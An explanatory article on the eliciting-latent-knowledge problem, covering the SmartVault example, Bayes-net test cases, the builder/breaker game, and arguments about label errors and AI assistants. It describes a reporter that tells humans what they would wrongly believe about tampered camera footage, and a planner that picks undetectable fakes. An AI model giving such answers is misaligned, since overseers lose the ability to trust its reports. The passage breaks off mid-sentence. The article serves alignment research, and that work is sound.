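# Checking alignment training objectives on simplified models of an AI's world knowledge

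## The problem that simplified world models are used to study

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their builders intend. A large part of it is choosing a training objective, which is the loss or reward, plus any added penalties, that training is meant to optimise. An objective can look sensible and still select behaviour that nobody wanted. This is hard to foresee with a large neural network, since nobody can write down beforehand how the network will come to represent the world. Some researchers therefore begin with a simplified world model, a small, fully specified stand-in for how an AI represents and reasons about the world. They assume that the AI works this way, then determine on paper which behaviour the proposed objective could select.

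The main worked case concerns an AI that has information its users lack. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described it in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that works on alignment theory. They wanted a way to train an AI to report latent variables. A latent variable is a fact about the world that the person asking cannot observe directly, and the AI should report such facts whenever it has worked them out.

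### The SmartVault

In the story, a building called the SmartVault uses sensors and actuators to protect a diamond from thieves. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators, so an AI operates them. The AI's predictor takes recent camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the AI carries out those actions. The planner searches over many action sequences and picks one whose forecast footage gets a high score from a model trained on human ratings of footage.

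A person can follow some of these action sequences from start to finish, but most are far too complicated and can be judged only by the footage. A plan that keeps the thief out produces footage of a diamond on its pedestal. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), the thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens and then takes the diamond, and a plan that allows this produces the same footage. The planner compares the two plans by their footage, so it won't rank the first above the second. If the fake is easier to arrange than real security, a thorough search may well find it, even without malice on anyone's part.

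The predictor, however, forecast the footage correctly, so its calculations almost certainly took the photograph into account. Christiano and colleagues want to extract that information by asking for it. They picture the predictor as working in two stages, first inferring what is happening and then turning the result into video. They add a component called the reporter, which shares the first stage. It receives a question in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, and answers from the predictor's internal state.

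An honest reporter would be very useful because someone who learns that the diamond is gone can reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked, and the planner can keep searching as hard as before. The most obvious alternative is to add more cameras, perhaps ones that watch each other. Christiano and colleagues think this is a sensible precaution but doubt that it would hold against sufficiently sophisticated plans. They also dislike the prospect of people having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

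Developers who want to train a reporter can get reliable labels only for easier scenes, because the footage fools people in the scenes that matter most. They could let a weak AI run the vault, so that any attempts at tampering are clumsy and visible, and have people answer questions about what happened. They could then train the reporter on those answers and hope that it stays honest on harder questions.

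### A Bayes net with four variables

Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what goes on inside the predictor. Christiano and colleagues use a simplified world model, supposing that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a graph of variables in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it, and each variable has a probability distribution given its parents.

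A small one for the vault could have four variables: whether a thief gets in, whether the diamond is there, whether a photograph covers the lens, and what the footage shows. Arrows run from the thief to the diamond and to the lens, and from both of those to the footage. Suppose that a thief gets in on one night in ten. On all other nights the diamond stays put and the lens stays clear. When a thief does get in, the diamond disappears half the time and, independently, a photograph goes over the lens half the time. The footage shows a diamond if the diamond is there or the photograph is. Multiplying the probabilities along the arrows gives a figure for every kind of night that can occur:

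| Thief | Diamond | Lens | Footage | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | there | clear | diamond | 0.900 |
| yes | there | clear | diamond | 0.025 |
| yes | there | covered | diamond | 0.025 |
| yes | gone | covered | diamond | 0.025 |
| yes | gone | clear | empty pedestal | 0.025 |

Conditioning on an observation means removing every row that contradicts it and rescaling the rest to sum to one. Before anyone sees the footage, the chance that the diamond is gone is 5%. Footage of a diamond rules out the last row, which leaves a total of 0.975, so the chance falls to 0.025 divided by 0.975, or about 2.6%. If the viewer then learns that a thief got in, the first row is ruled out too. Three equally likely rows remain, and the chance that the diamond is gone rises to one in three.

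Larger nets work the same way, but every extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations. Christiano and colleagues suggest imagining the full list of combinations anyway, but note that a realistic system would need an approximate method.

### Two reporters with the same training loss

In the test case of Christiano and colleagues, the human and the predictor reason with different Bayes nets. We can take the four-variable net as the human's. The predictor's net is much bigger and covers what each action does to the locks, the wiring and the lens. The predictor fixes the action sequence and the first part of the video at their actual values, computes the probabilities of everything else, and uses them to predict the rest of the video.

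The desired reporter is the direct translator, which maps the predictor's own beliefs into human concepts. The two nets need not share any variables. For example, the predictor might have one variable for each point in space, recording what is there, while the human has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The direct translator then finds the diamond among the points and sets the human's variable accordingly. The idea is less secure outside such clear cases, and Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot say precisely what these translating functions should do, or even why they should exist in general.

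The unwanted reporter is the human simulator. It takes only the action sequence and the video, feeds them into a copy of the human's net, and answers with whatever a human would conclude.

On a night when nothing happens, the footage shows a diamond, and both reporters answer that the diamond is there. If a thief leaves an empty pedestal in full view, both answer that it is gone. The reporters disagree if the thief covers the lens first. In the predictor's net, it is then nearly certain that the diamond is outside the building, so the direct translator answers that it is gone. A human who sees the footage but cannot interpret the action sequence still gives the diamond a 97% chance of being there, so the human simulator answers that it is there.

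The training data contains only the first two kinds of night, because developers chose scenes that people can judge. In these scenes, what a human concludes matches what actually happened. The two reporters therefore give the same answers and have exactly the same loss, and adding any number of similar scenes would not distinguish them. Which reporter training produces then depends on the training process's prior, which is its preference among solutions that fit the data equally well.

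Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. If the training data includes a third-night scene labeled with the human's wrong answer, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and training penalizes the direct translator for being right. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume that the labels contain no errors, which gives a proposed objective its best chance of success.

Christiano had written both reporters down as formulas earlier that year, in *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches* (2021). There the human's world model consists of possible histories of the world *s*, a probability *P* for each, and a function *O* that gives what an observer would see in each. Given a question *q* and an observation ω, the human finds the histories that fit and answers from those:

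HumanAnswer(*q*, ω) = Answer(*q*, *P*(*s* | *O*(*s*) = ω))

The AI has its own histories *s*′, probabilities *P*′ and observation function *O*′, together with a correspondence *c* that turns its histories into the human's:

IntendedAnswer(*q*, ω) = Answer(*q*, *c*(*P*′(*s*′ | *O*′(*s*′) = ω)))

The first formula does not contain *c*. Christiano worried that *c* might be complicated, so that a training process that favours short descriptions would select the first formula and leave out the translation. He called the argument "kind of shaky" and wanted to try it on specific examples.

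### The builder and breaker game

The reasoning about the vault was one round of a game that Christiano and colleagues use to test their own ideas. A builder proposes training strategies, and a breaker looks for ways they fail.

1. The builder proposes a strategy. In the round above, it was to train the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence.
2. The breaker proposes a test case: a simplified world model for the AI, another for the human, and a rule for how the human labels data.
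3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to produce in that test case, here the direct translator.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead, here the human simulator.
5. The builder may contest this by asking for more detail, by pointing out an inconsistency in the scenario, or by arguing that the strategy would select the good reporter after all.

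If the builder's defence holds, the breaker has to find a new test case; otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy. The breaker has to show only that a failure is possible, not that it is likely, but the failure must be one in which the reporter gives a clearly wrong answer that the AI knows is wrong. The game ends with either a strategy that seems to work on paper and is ready for experiments, or a test case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of.

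Most moves are informal. The players leave out details they expect they could supply, as a mathematician leaves out routine steps of a proof. Filling in those details sometimes changes the result. *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) describes a failure story about an AI that predicts everything by simulating physics at a very low level. The story turned out to be impossible, because the simulation would have had to include the computer running it. But the same difficulty returned in a revised story, where the AI handles some things roughly and still uses an alien, lower-level model for others.

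The simplified world models in this literature are Bayes nets, logic engines (which derive statements from axioms), simulated worlds such as the Game of Life, and very small neural networks.

Researchers study these problems on paper instead of training a network and observing it partly because this is faster. Christiano and colleagues argue that they can check many strategies in the time it would take to implement and test one, and Christiano adds that thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often easier than finding out how it behaves in practice. They also wanted to study failures that the models of 2021 were too weak to show. A human simulator does harm only once the AI can arrange or foresee events that people cannot detect, and ARC feared that little time might pass between when such failures become easy to study and when someone urgently needs a remedy. Only this second reason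 becomes weaker as models improve.

Christiano and colleagues agree that no real network is a Bayes net. They argue that Bayes nets are still a plausible way of reasoning about some parts of the world some of the time, and that it would be odd for a sound method to fail just because the predictor was tidy. Christiano had earlier made a similar argument that none of the alignment schemes he had seen relied on the AI's thinking being messy, so a scheme that fails on simple reasoning is unlikely to work on complicated reasoning. This argument rests on the proposals known at the time, and somebody could in principle design a method that exploits the mess. Christiano also didn't expect theory alone to be enough. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work mattered.

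### From ontological crises to the ARC report

De Blanc (2011) named the underlying difficulty ten years earlier in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, which examines what happens to an agent's goal when the agent replaces its ontology, the set of basic things it uses to model the world. For example, someone might define an agent's goal as keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent later adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, the goal no longer refers to anything in particular.

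De Blanc proposed looking for a map φ from the states of the new model to the states of the old one, and a second map φ⁻¹ going back, such that either model can simulate the other, a relation computer scientists call bisimulation. If a state of the new model is translated into the old one, the old model predicts the effect of an action, and the result is translated back, the outcome should match the new model's direct prediction. If *T*₀ and *T*₁ are the old and new tables of transition probabilities, the condition is φ⁻¹*T*₀φ ≈ *T*₁ for every action, with a matching condition in the other direction and similar ones for sensor readings. A search program adjusts both maps to make the total mismatch as small as it can.

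De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells, then discovers that it has five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. After ten runs, the best map matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and split the new middle cell almost evenly, 0.503 to 0.496, between the two old middle cells. The translated goal was still to stand at the right-hand end, as one would hope.

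The method goes wrong when sensors mislead, which the corridor's sensors never do. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a world in state X that looks to a human like state Y because someone has tampered with the sensors. Mapping X to Y is the human simulator's mistake, but the bisimulation criterion favours that map because it reproduces the human's expectations exactly. De Blanc had not claimed a general solution and described the method as ad hoc.

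In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that an agent that scores well on a reward defined by its observations is likely to be one that seizes control of its observation channel. The score should therefore depend on the world itself. But if the goal is to have a lot of diamond, defined by its atomic structure, and the agent's model of the world is an arbitrary computer program, it is unclear what in the program represents diamond. They called this the ontology identification problem. In January 2015, MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a longer treatment by Soares of agents that must learn about, and pursue goals in, a universe that contains them.

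Christiano's 2021 posts framed the question in terms of machine learning, with a training set and a loss. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021) describes early versions of the two reporters, an "intended" policy that answers honestly and an "instrumental" policy that gives whatever answers earn a low loss. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* came out of a week of work with Christiano on the world-model mismatch problem. It is an unfinished attempt at an algorithm for one hard case, and its author later marked it as obsolete in light of the ARC report.

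That report came out in December 2021. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that MIRI's researchers had been interested in the problem long before they were. Their own version asked only for right answers to straightforward questions, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and considered only a predictor trained by gradient descent, the standard procedure that adjusts a network's parameters step by step to lower its loss. ARC also offered cash prizes for new builder moves, as Cold Takes' *AI alignment research links* reported. Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that within a year they would be well on the way to solving the problem, or at least to understanding why it is difficult. Christiano gave perhaps even odds that a solution for the worst case exists, and an impossibility theorem from June 2026 now bears on that question.

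## Writing a test case and deciding what counts as a failure

A breaker who wants to show that a training objective could fail has to write down five things:

1. The AI's world model: the ways the world could be, how likely each one is, and what the camera would show in each.
2. The human's world model, in the same form.
3. The labeling rule: which scenes people label, which question they answer, and how they arrive at an answer.
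4. The wanted reporter, as a definite rule that leads from the AI's model to an answer.
5. The unwanted reporter, as another definite rule that does at least as well in training.

The world models need not be Bayes nets. Christiano and Xu also considered deduction from a set of axioms. Most other details can be left unspecified; Christiano and colleagues remark, for example, that who is president in 2024 makes no difference to a training strategy. But the unwanted reporter has to be one that training might plausibly produce. Christiano and colleagues leave out reporters that answer correctly until 2022 and then say "banana", because they expect ordinary regularization, which discourages needlessly elaborate solutions, to prevent them.

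### Two maps from the AI's model to the human's

In Christiano's 2021 formulas for the two reporters, the human's world model is *W* = (*S*, *P*, Ω, *O*). *S* is the set of possible histories of the world, *P* gives their probabilities, Ω is the set of possible observations, such as videos, and *O* is an observation function. A history might list some rigid objects and how they move over time. *P* covers both how the world is likely to start out (cars on roads, fish in the sea) and how it is likely to develop.

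The AI's model is *W*′ = (*S*′, *P*′, Ω, *O*′). Ω has no prime because the human and the AI watch the same footage. The intended map *c* goes from *S*′ to *S* and takes each of the AI's histories to the human history that describes the same events. A second route from *S*′ to *S* goes through the footage. One takes the AI's history *s*′, works out what the camera would show, and asks what a human would infer from that:

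*c*\*(*s*′) = *P*(*s* | *O*(*s*) = *O*′(*s*′))

The result is a probability distribution, since several human histories may fit the same footage. The direct translator uses *c* and the human simulator uses *c*\*.

The two maps differ when something has corrupted the observations. Let REAL be a human history in which the diamond is on its pedestal, and FAKE one in which somebody has hacked the camera. Let REAL′ and FAKE′ be the AI's versions. The intended map sends REAL′ to REAL and FAKE′ to FAKE, while the indirect map sends both to REAL. Christiano noticed that this makes the output of *c*\* jump abruptly. If the hack leaves a visible glitch, *c*\* gives the right answer, but if the glitch disappears, the answer flips, although hardly anything has changed in the AI's model. He hoped to train against such jumps but couldn't find a reliable way to define which of the AI's histories are close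 together.

Even *c* loses information. If the AI's model includes bacteria and the human's doesn't, the intended map drops the bacteria, and as far as the human can tell, Alice has fallen ill by bad luck. Christiano at first expected this to be a severe problem. He later came to think, tentatively, that events people can't understand do harm only through consequences they can understand. If he is right, a test case can stick to plain questions about diamonds.

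### A worked example

Suppose the diamond is present in 90% of scenes and a thief has taken it in the other 10%. In training, every theft leaves an empty pedestal in view. In deployment, half the thefts leave a fake image that no human can tell from a real one. The predictor can infer what happened from the action sequence, which the human can't interpret.

In this test case, both models contain the same three histories: the diamond is there, it is visibly stolen, or it is stolen and its image is faked. The intended map only has to match each history with the same history in the other model, which is about as simple as *c* could be. The human considers fakes possible but rare, and gives the three histories probabilities of 0.900, 0.099 and 0.001. Given an image of a diamond, the human puts the chance that the diamond is there at 0.900 divided by 0.901, or 99.9%, so answers "there".

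Out of 1,000 training scenes, 900 show a diamond that is present and 100 show an empty pedestal. Both reporters get every one right. Their deployment results follow.

| What happened | Scenes per 1,000 | Image | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond there | 900 | diamond | there | there |
| Visible theft | 50 | empty pedestal | gone | gone |
| Faked theft | 50 | diamond | gone | there |

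The human simulator is right in 95% of the 1,000 scenes, but it misses every faked theft, and those are the only scenes in which the owner needed a reporter. Of the 950 scenes that look safe, it is wrong about 50, an error rate of 5.3%.

The 5.3% applies to unselected scenes, but a planner chooses the plan with the highest score. Suppose one candidate plan in twenty leads to a perfect fake and the planner considers 100 plans. The chance that at least one is a fake is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Suppose also that the best genuine defence leaves a 1% chance of a visible theft. The human simulator scores that plan at 0.99 × 0.999, or 98.9%. A fake shows a diamond whatever happens to the real one, so it scores 99.9%. The planner therefore picks a fake whenever it finds one. With the direct translator, fakes would score zero and the planner would pick the genuine defence.

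Christiano made the same point without numbers when he argued that corrupted sensors can display a level of security that no real defence could reach. Christiano and colleagues agree that developers could avoid the risk by not building planners that choose incomprehensible plans based on the plans' predicted results. But they worry that such planners will work very well and that somebody will build them anyway.

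### What a few wrong labels do

So far every label has been correct. If five of 10,000 training scenes contain a fake that the labeler missed, the direct translator's answers differ from the labels on those five scenes, while the human simulator, which copies the labeler's mistakes, still matches every label.

One can express the handicap in bits. To reproduce the labels exactly, the direct translator would need a list of five exceptions, which takes about 60 bits to specify among 10,000 scenes. If training favours the shortest total description, it selects the direct translator only if that reporter is at least 60 bits shorter than the human simulator. With 50 missed fakes, the figure is about 450 bits. Only systematic mistakes have this effect. If a labeler sometimes presses the wrong key at random, neither reporter can predict the errors, so both need the same number of extra bits to list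 them.

Some people consider label errors the central obstacle. Christiano and colleagues cite Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who was tentatively hopeful about the problem for the machine learning of the time but expected trouble with sufficiently powerful AI, because the best predictor of the labels will always take into account the person who produces them. Christiano and colleagues give label errors a lower priority, because training could produce a human simulator even from perfect labels. Also, an objective that favoured the direct translator on perfect data would still favour it if some small number of labels were wrong, just as a 100-bit advantage would outweigh the five missed fakes above.

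One remedy they list is for the loss to penalize an answer only if a person finds it unambiguously worse than some alternative. This works badly for probabilities, because if the reporter gives the diamond a 10% chance of staying put and it does stay put, nobody can say for sure that the reporter was wrong. Their more detailed setup avoids this problem by having the predictor draw one concrete version of events at random, so that the reporter answers questions only about that version. Another remedy is for a second AI to point out how the labeler might be mistaken, so that the labeler could then decline to judge.

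Another option is to learn from fewer examples. If 10,000 labels are enough, an error rate well below one in 10,000 will probably leave no errors. But an obvious way to save data is to let the reporter share parameters with the predictor, which may already contain a good model of how people think, and that would make the human simulator easier to learn too. Finally, developers could look for the few labels that most influence the reporter's answers in scenes where the two reporters disagree, then recheck or discard those labels. That requires known examples of such scenes, which may be hard to find. Christiano and colleagues present these ideas as plausible but report no experiments.

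### When a wrong answer counts

A reporter will make some mistakes simply because the predictor is ignorant, and the breaker gets no credit for those. Christiano and colleagues require three things of a counterexample:

- The AI understands the question. It is enough if the AI can predict how people would answer nearly any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
- The answer is unambiguously wrong. The question should concern something concrete that people easily understand, and the scene should be a central example of it.
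- The AI knows that the answer is wrong. The clearest sign is that it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event took place.

The third condition is the slippery one. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge and don't expect one before the problem is solved. They offer a list of signs instead. None of the signs is strictly necessary, but a case that shows all of them is strong evidence against a proposal. Applied to the vault, the list runs roughly as follows:

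- The question is about a definite fact, here whether the diamond is on the pedestal, and it means the same thing in this scene as in the training scenes.
- The two possible answers are far apart.
- The fact has visible effects that people roughly understand.
- The AI can predict how people talk about the fact, and it answers correctly in scenes where people can tell.
- The fact matters to the AI's own task, so that the best forecast would have been very different if the fact had been different.
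- Something in the AI's computation reliably tracks the fact, and its forecasts are better for that reason.
- In the disputed scene, the same feature gives the AI a much better forecast than it would have got if the wrong answer had been true.

The worked example fails the last of these if the fake image matches the real one in every pixel, because the AI's forecast would have been just as good had the diamond never moved. The breaker can fix this by making the fake differ in some detail that people overlook, such as how reflections shift during the night. The AI then forecasts the reflections correctly only because it has worked out that the camera is filming a photograph.

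Borderline scenes don't count as failures. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake has plainly robbed the vault. But if someone replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time with new carbon atoms over many years, it is unclear whether a robbery has happened, so a breaker should not rest a case on it. An AI that thinks in terms of constantly changing physical fields, with no basic notion of a chair, should still say yes when asked whether an untouched chair is the one somebody sat on a minute ago. If someone has secretly replaced the chair with a lookalike, the AI clearly fails if it says the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it.

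The standard is looser where people have no explanation of their own. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number, and he says seven because tiny machines in his brain nudged him towards it. Christiano and colleagues would accept "chance" as the reason, because people had no better explanation for such choices anyway. But if the machines make him say that Paris is the capital of France, it is wrong to report that he learned it at school, because people do have a model of how someone recalls a fact, and that process didn't take place. In both cases, they want the reporter to tell the truth about why things look normal, as far as people could understand it.

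### Whether one conceivable failure is enough

The rules don't let a builder dismiss the vault example just because no trained network is a Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues require only that a scenario involve no contradiction and break no physical law, and this one meets both conditions. The builder may still name a feature of real learning that the simplified model lacks and that might save the strategy. The breaker must then produce a test case that includes that feature. Christiano and colleagues tried a number of other simple world models and found similar counterexamples in all of them. If anything, they expect the messiness of a real AI to make honest reporting harder.

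They do allow that messiness could change the size at which a method starts to fail. They imagine, as a caricature, a method that works as long as the predictor's Bayes net has fewer than 10⁹ parameters. In a realistic, messy AI, the same method might work up to 10¹² parameters, because most of those would not describe one big model in which inference takes place. The numbers are made up, but the concession is considerable, because a developer who only needs a method for the next system might be content with one that fails at a thousand times the size.

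It takes experiments to find out how closely real networks resemble these models, and the question is hard to settle. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026* still maintained that nobody knows whether a preference that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, expresses refers to things in the world or to its own inputs.

Even someone who accepts the Bayes net might think it too strict to reject an objective over a single conceivable failure. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris went through the reasons for assuming the worst, two of which he had been confusing. If a misaligned AI is searching for a way past its overseers, blocking some of its options does very little, because it will use another. Gradient descent isn't searching for a way to hurt anyone, so if training could produce some bad models, what matters is how common they are. If half of the possible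 results were fine, there would be an even chance of getting a fine one.

Both situations occur in the vault example. The planner searches, so one kind of undetectable fake is enough to make the human simulator's answers worthless. The example also proves that the objective permits training to produce a human simulator, but estimating how often that would happen requires evidence beyond the two equal training losses.

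Shlegeris has another reason for assuming the worst, which applies even if the worst is unlikely. The inventors of public-key cryptography assumed that an eavesdropper reads every message, though they knew this is usually false. A method that works under that assumption also works when nobody is listening. If no such method had existed, they would have learned that people need some other way to keep eavesdroppers out.

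Shlegeris also argues that people who expect things to go well should prepare for worlds that are worse than they expect. Suppose that the chance *p* of a good outcome rises with progress on alignment along a logistic (S-shaped) curve. The slope of the curve is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 when *p* is 1% or 99%. A little extra progress therefore raises *p* about 25 times as much at even odds as at either of those extremes. Mary Phuong, whom Shlegeris credits, proposed separating reasons to believe that things will go badly from reasons to work on the cases where they do. ARC mostly defends its method with reasons of the second kind. Christiano and colleagues argue that a very demanding goal narrows the search for ideas, and that knowing where the best strategies could fail helps experimenters decide what to measure.

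A commenter on Shlegeris's post, who had written a doctoral thesis about worst-case assumptions, objected that in machine learning they usually make a problem impossible. The objection appeals to a theorem in Wolpert and Macready (1997), *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, which says that an algorithm that does better than others on one class of problems does worse on another. *What are the no free lunch theorems* quotes a reply by David Dalrymple, who drew nearly the opposite lesson. He argued that brute-force search is already as good as anything in the worst case, so the standard is too easy to be interesting and researchers have to look at average cases. The first commenter answered that people need an acceptable solution, and that the best available worst-case solution is usually terrible.

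The theorem is less of a problem for ARC's project than it might seem, because ARC doesn't ask for a reporter that copes with an arbitrary world. The predictor has already learned to forecast this one, and the reporter only has to pass on what the predictor has learned. The theorem's lesson does apply to the step from labeled scenes to unlabeled ones. Since both reporters fit all the labels, something other than the labels has to favor the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues accept this, and say that any hope of generalization depends on regularization or on some hypothesis about what gradient descent tends to learn. Their worst case therefore covers the ways a predictor might work, but it can't cover every prior a training process might have. This doesn't resolve the commenter's broader disagreement. He expected many assumptions with good experimental support to keep holding as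 AI becomes far more capable, so he thought giving them up made the problem harder for no good reason.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, made a similar complaint in the discussion of *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, a later post about the method. He said the game pushes researchers to accept one speculative danger after another until they are considering only a tiny, contorted set of the possible solutions. Suppose developers reward a pretrained network for approaching diamonds. The breaker points out that the same rewards would also suit a network that cares about the rewards themselves. Turner conjectured that the early updates would build on the network's existing concept of a diamond, before it modelled its own training in any detail. He thought that experiments could reduce the uncertainty, but that breakers tend to conclude that simple reward training won't work and move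 on.

The post's author replied that a builder is free to make that argument or to run the experiment, and Turner agreed that he objected to the usual practice, not to the rules. They still disagreed about how much people could learn from the networks of the time about much more capable ones. The post itself suggests a milder version of the game in which the builder argues for a probability and the breaker attacks it. Under those rules, the vault example alone would not defeat the baseline strategy. The builder would have to defend an estimate of how often training produces a human simulator, and the breaker would have to show that the estimate is too low.

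## Checking changes to the training data on a Bayes net

The human simulator does well in training because every label comes from someone watching the footage. It would do worse if someone could correctly label scenes in which the footage fools the observer. Christiano and colleagues again used Bayes nets to examine three ways of getting such labels.

It helps to sort tampering by the knowledge needed to recognize it. In the table, the first three reporters each answer as a particular person would after seeing the action sequence and the forecast footage.

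| Tampering relies on | Ordinary observer | Observer who checks every possibility | Observer taught by AI assistants | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a trick in plain view | reports it | reports it | reports it | reports it |
| a software flaw people could think of | usually misses it | reports it | reports it | reports it |
| an effect that assistants can explain within the budget | misses it | misses it | reports it | reports it |
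| an effect that they can't explain within the budget | misses it | misses it | misses it | reports it |

Labels for easy scenes cover only the first row, where all four reporters agree. These labels rule out a reporter that gets easy scenes wrong, but not the human simulator. To rule that out too, developers need correct labels for the rows below.

### Labels from the person who planned the tampering

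One way to get them is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool colleagues who are watching, and then answer the questions. Suppose people could think of a hundred software flaws in the camera if they looked. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around flaw 9. An equally clever observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone has used them, and concludes that nothing is wrong.

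If observers think of three flaws at random, they include the right one only 3% of the time. A reporter that simulates such an observer is therefore wrong in about 97% of scenes of this kind. The direct translator is right whenever the predictor has inferred what the operator did.

The breaker's next reporter simulates an observer who checks all hundred flaws. The operator's plan used only ordinary human knowledge, so the observer would have understood it if the operator had explained it. Perfect inference in the human's net would take far too much computation, but this reporter only needs to do the best inference it can. If the predictor correctly forecast that the hacked camera would show a normal room, it must have identified flaw 9, and the breaker assumes that the reporter can find it too. If the predictor missed flaw 9, the direct translator can't report it and gets the same scene wrong.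 In both cases, the direct translator does no better than this reporter on the scene.

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) describes a very general move for the breaker. Given any loss function, the breaker looks for a case where the model chooses whatever output minimizes the loss. Here, the model would imitate the new labeling process instead of the old one.

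The new reporter fails once the SmartVault AI uses something missing from the human's net. Christiano and colleagues imagine a fact about transistors that lets the AI corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless, for physical reasons no person understands. The reporter won't find the attack, however thoroughly it searches the human's net.

A builder might object that a reporter simulating the operator should notice that no operator could have planned such a thing. Christiano and colleagues answer that a person who triggered the effect would probably have done so by accident, so the reporter would simulate an operator as surprised as the observer. They concede that luck isn't the most likely explanation, but the training data contained nothing so improbable, so the reporter could easily generalize this way. The most likely explanation might also be worse, for example that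 someone has assassinated the operator and a more intelligent AI is now making the decisions.

Using more labelers doesn't remove the difficulty. Christiano and colleagues already let "the human's net" stand for the combined knowledge of many people, each labeling the scenes they understand. During the contest, a reader suggested training on labelers of widely varying ability, so that the reporter would learn to extrapolate beyond the best of them. ARC replied by imagining a net that contains everything such tricks could extract. A reporter that reasons in that net fits all the labels, but the predictor's net came from a different process and may still contain more.

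### Labels from people with AI assistants

If the problem is that people don't know enough, AI assistants could teach them. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" to mean all the ordinary ways people improve their understanding of the world, from reading books to running experiments. Assistants would speed this up, but they would need to be trained safely, perhaps by debate or by splitting tasks into pieces small enough for people to check. None of these methods is fully worked out. Christiano and colleagues assume they succeed anyway, because Christiano had come to think the most severe difficulties would remain even if they did.

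With this help, an operator can learn about the transistor effect, use it on purpose and label the scene correctly. A reporter confined to the original human net gets that scene wrong. But a reporter that uses the best net people could reach with the available help still matches the labels, because they all come from people whose knowledge is in that net. This reporter fails if the predictor has learned something outside that net and the planner uses it.

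The counterexample depends on the limit on help, which comes from a requirement called competitiveness. Christiano and colleagues compare any proposal with an "unaligned benchmark", the model developers would train if they didn't care about honest answers. The honest version must take about as much computation to train, run about as fast and do about as well at the original task. Ideally, the extra computation it needs would grow more slowly than the computation the benchmark needs. A safe method that didn't meet this requirement could go unused, because developers would have a strong incentive to choose the system that needs less computation.

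For example, suppose training the predictor takes 100 units of computation and teaches it an obscure physical effect. The developers have another 10 units for assistants, but assistants good enough to discover and explain the effect would take 300. No operator learns of the effect, so it never appears in a correctly labeled scene.

### Whether gradient descent learns more cheaply than science

Nobody has measured the 300 units. Christiano and colleagues argue that gradient descent changes a network in whatever way improves its forecasts, while people change their minds through arguments and experiments they can follow. There is no obvious reason why both should need the same resources to gain the same knowledge. To illustrate, they compare a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, an AI model that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a particular protein folds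 as it does. They find it very plausible that the second would take far more resources to train.

That is a reason to take the gap seriously, but it is weak evidence about the gap's size. Christiano and colleagues say that the claim may be only superficially plausible, and that a builder could defeat it by showing that groups of people can learn anything gradient descent can. They don't see how the builder would do this, or how the builder could refute a breaker who answers "no" every time someone asks whether a particular experiment would reveal the fact. This makes the breaker's position easy to defend, but a developer deciding whether to rely on AI assistants would want to know how often such gaps occur.

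The breaker needs only one effect that the predictor learned and the assistants missed, provided that effect makes undetectable tampering possible. Gradient descent doesn't have to be more efficient than science in general, and Christiano and colleagues allow that science may be more efficient at producing some kinds of knowledge.

A less strict budget would make the strategy in the example above work, since 300 units would be enough for the assistants. But the breaker can then write a new test case in which they need 3,000, so no fixed multiple works in every test case. In practice, a developer might still accept a threefold gap.

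Another reader asked whether ARC would consider the problem solved if computation were unlimited. ARC guessed that the strategy would still fail, at least without a lot more work, though the counterexamples would be stranger. Developers would still have finite training data and no plan for collecting it. It isn't clear that people reasoning together would ever discover all the relevant science, however long they had. Goal-directed processes might also arise within such a long deliberation and take it over. ARC admitted that these counterexamples were a bit messy.

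ARC also had no example of a method that would definitely work but needed a great deal of computation. The usual fallback is to train the AI to predict what people would predict, instead of what will happen, but this limits how capable the AI can become. ARC guessed that a method taking exponentially longer than ordinary training would be about as hard to find as one taking ten times longer. The neat counterexample to the strategy of using assistants therefore depends on the budget limit, but removing the limit doesn't prove that the strategy works.

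### Searching for the best change to the human's net

If gradient descent is a more efficient way to learn, perhaps people can use what it finds. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) explains Christiano's scheme for doing this. Its example is a set of labeled dog photos in which every husky is standing on snow, while the unlabeled photos include huskies on grass. A network could learn that a husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog, or that white pixels at the bottom mean "husky". Both rules fit the labeled photos, but a person would find the second one absurd.

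Imitative generalisation searches for written instructions that explain the labels and that people also find believable. Let *Z* be a set of instructions, *x*ᵢ a photo and *y*ᵢ its label. As *notes on learning the prior* sets out the objective, the search looks for

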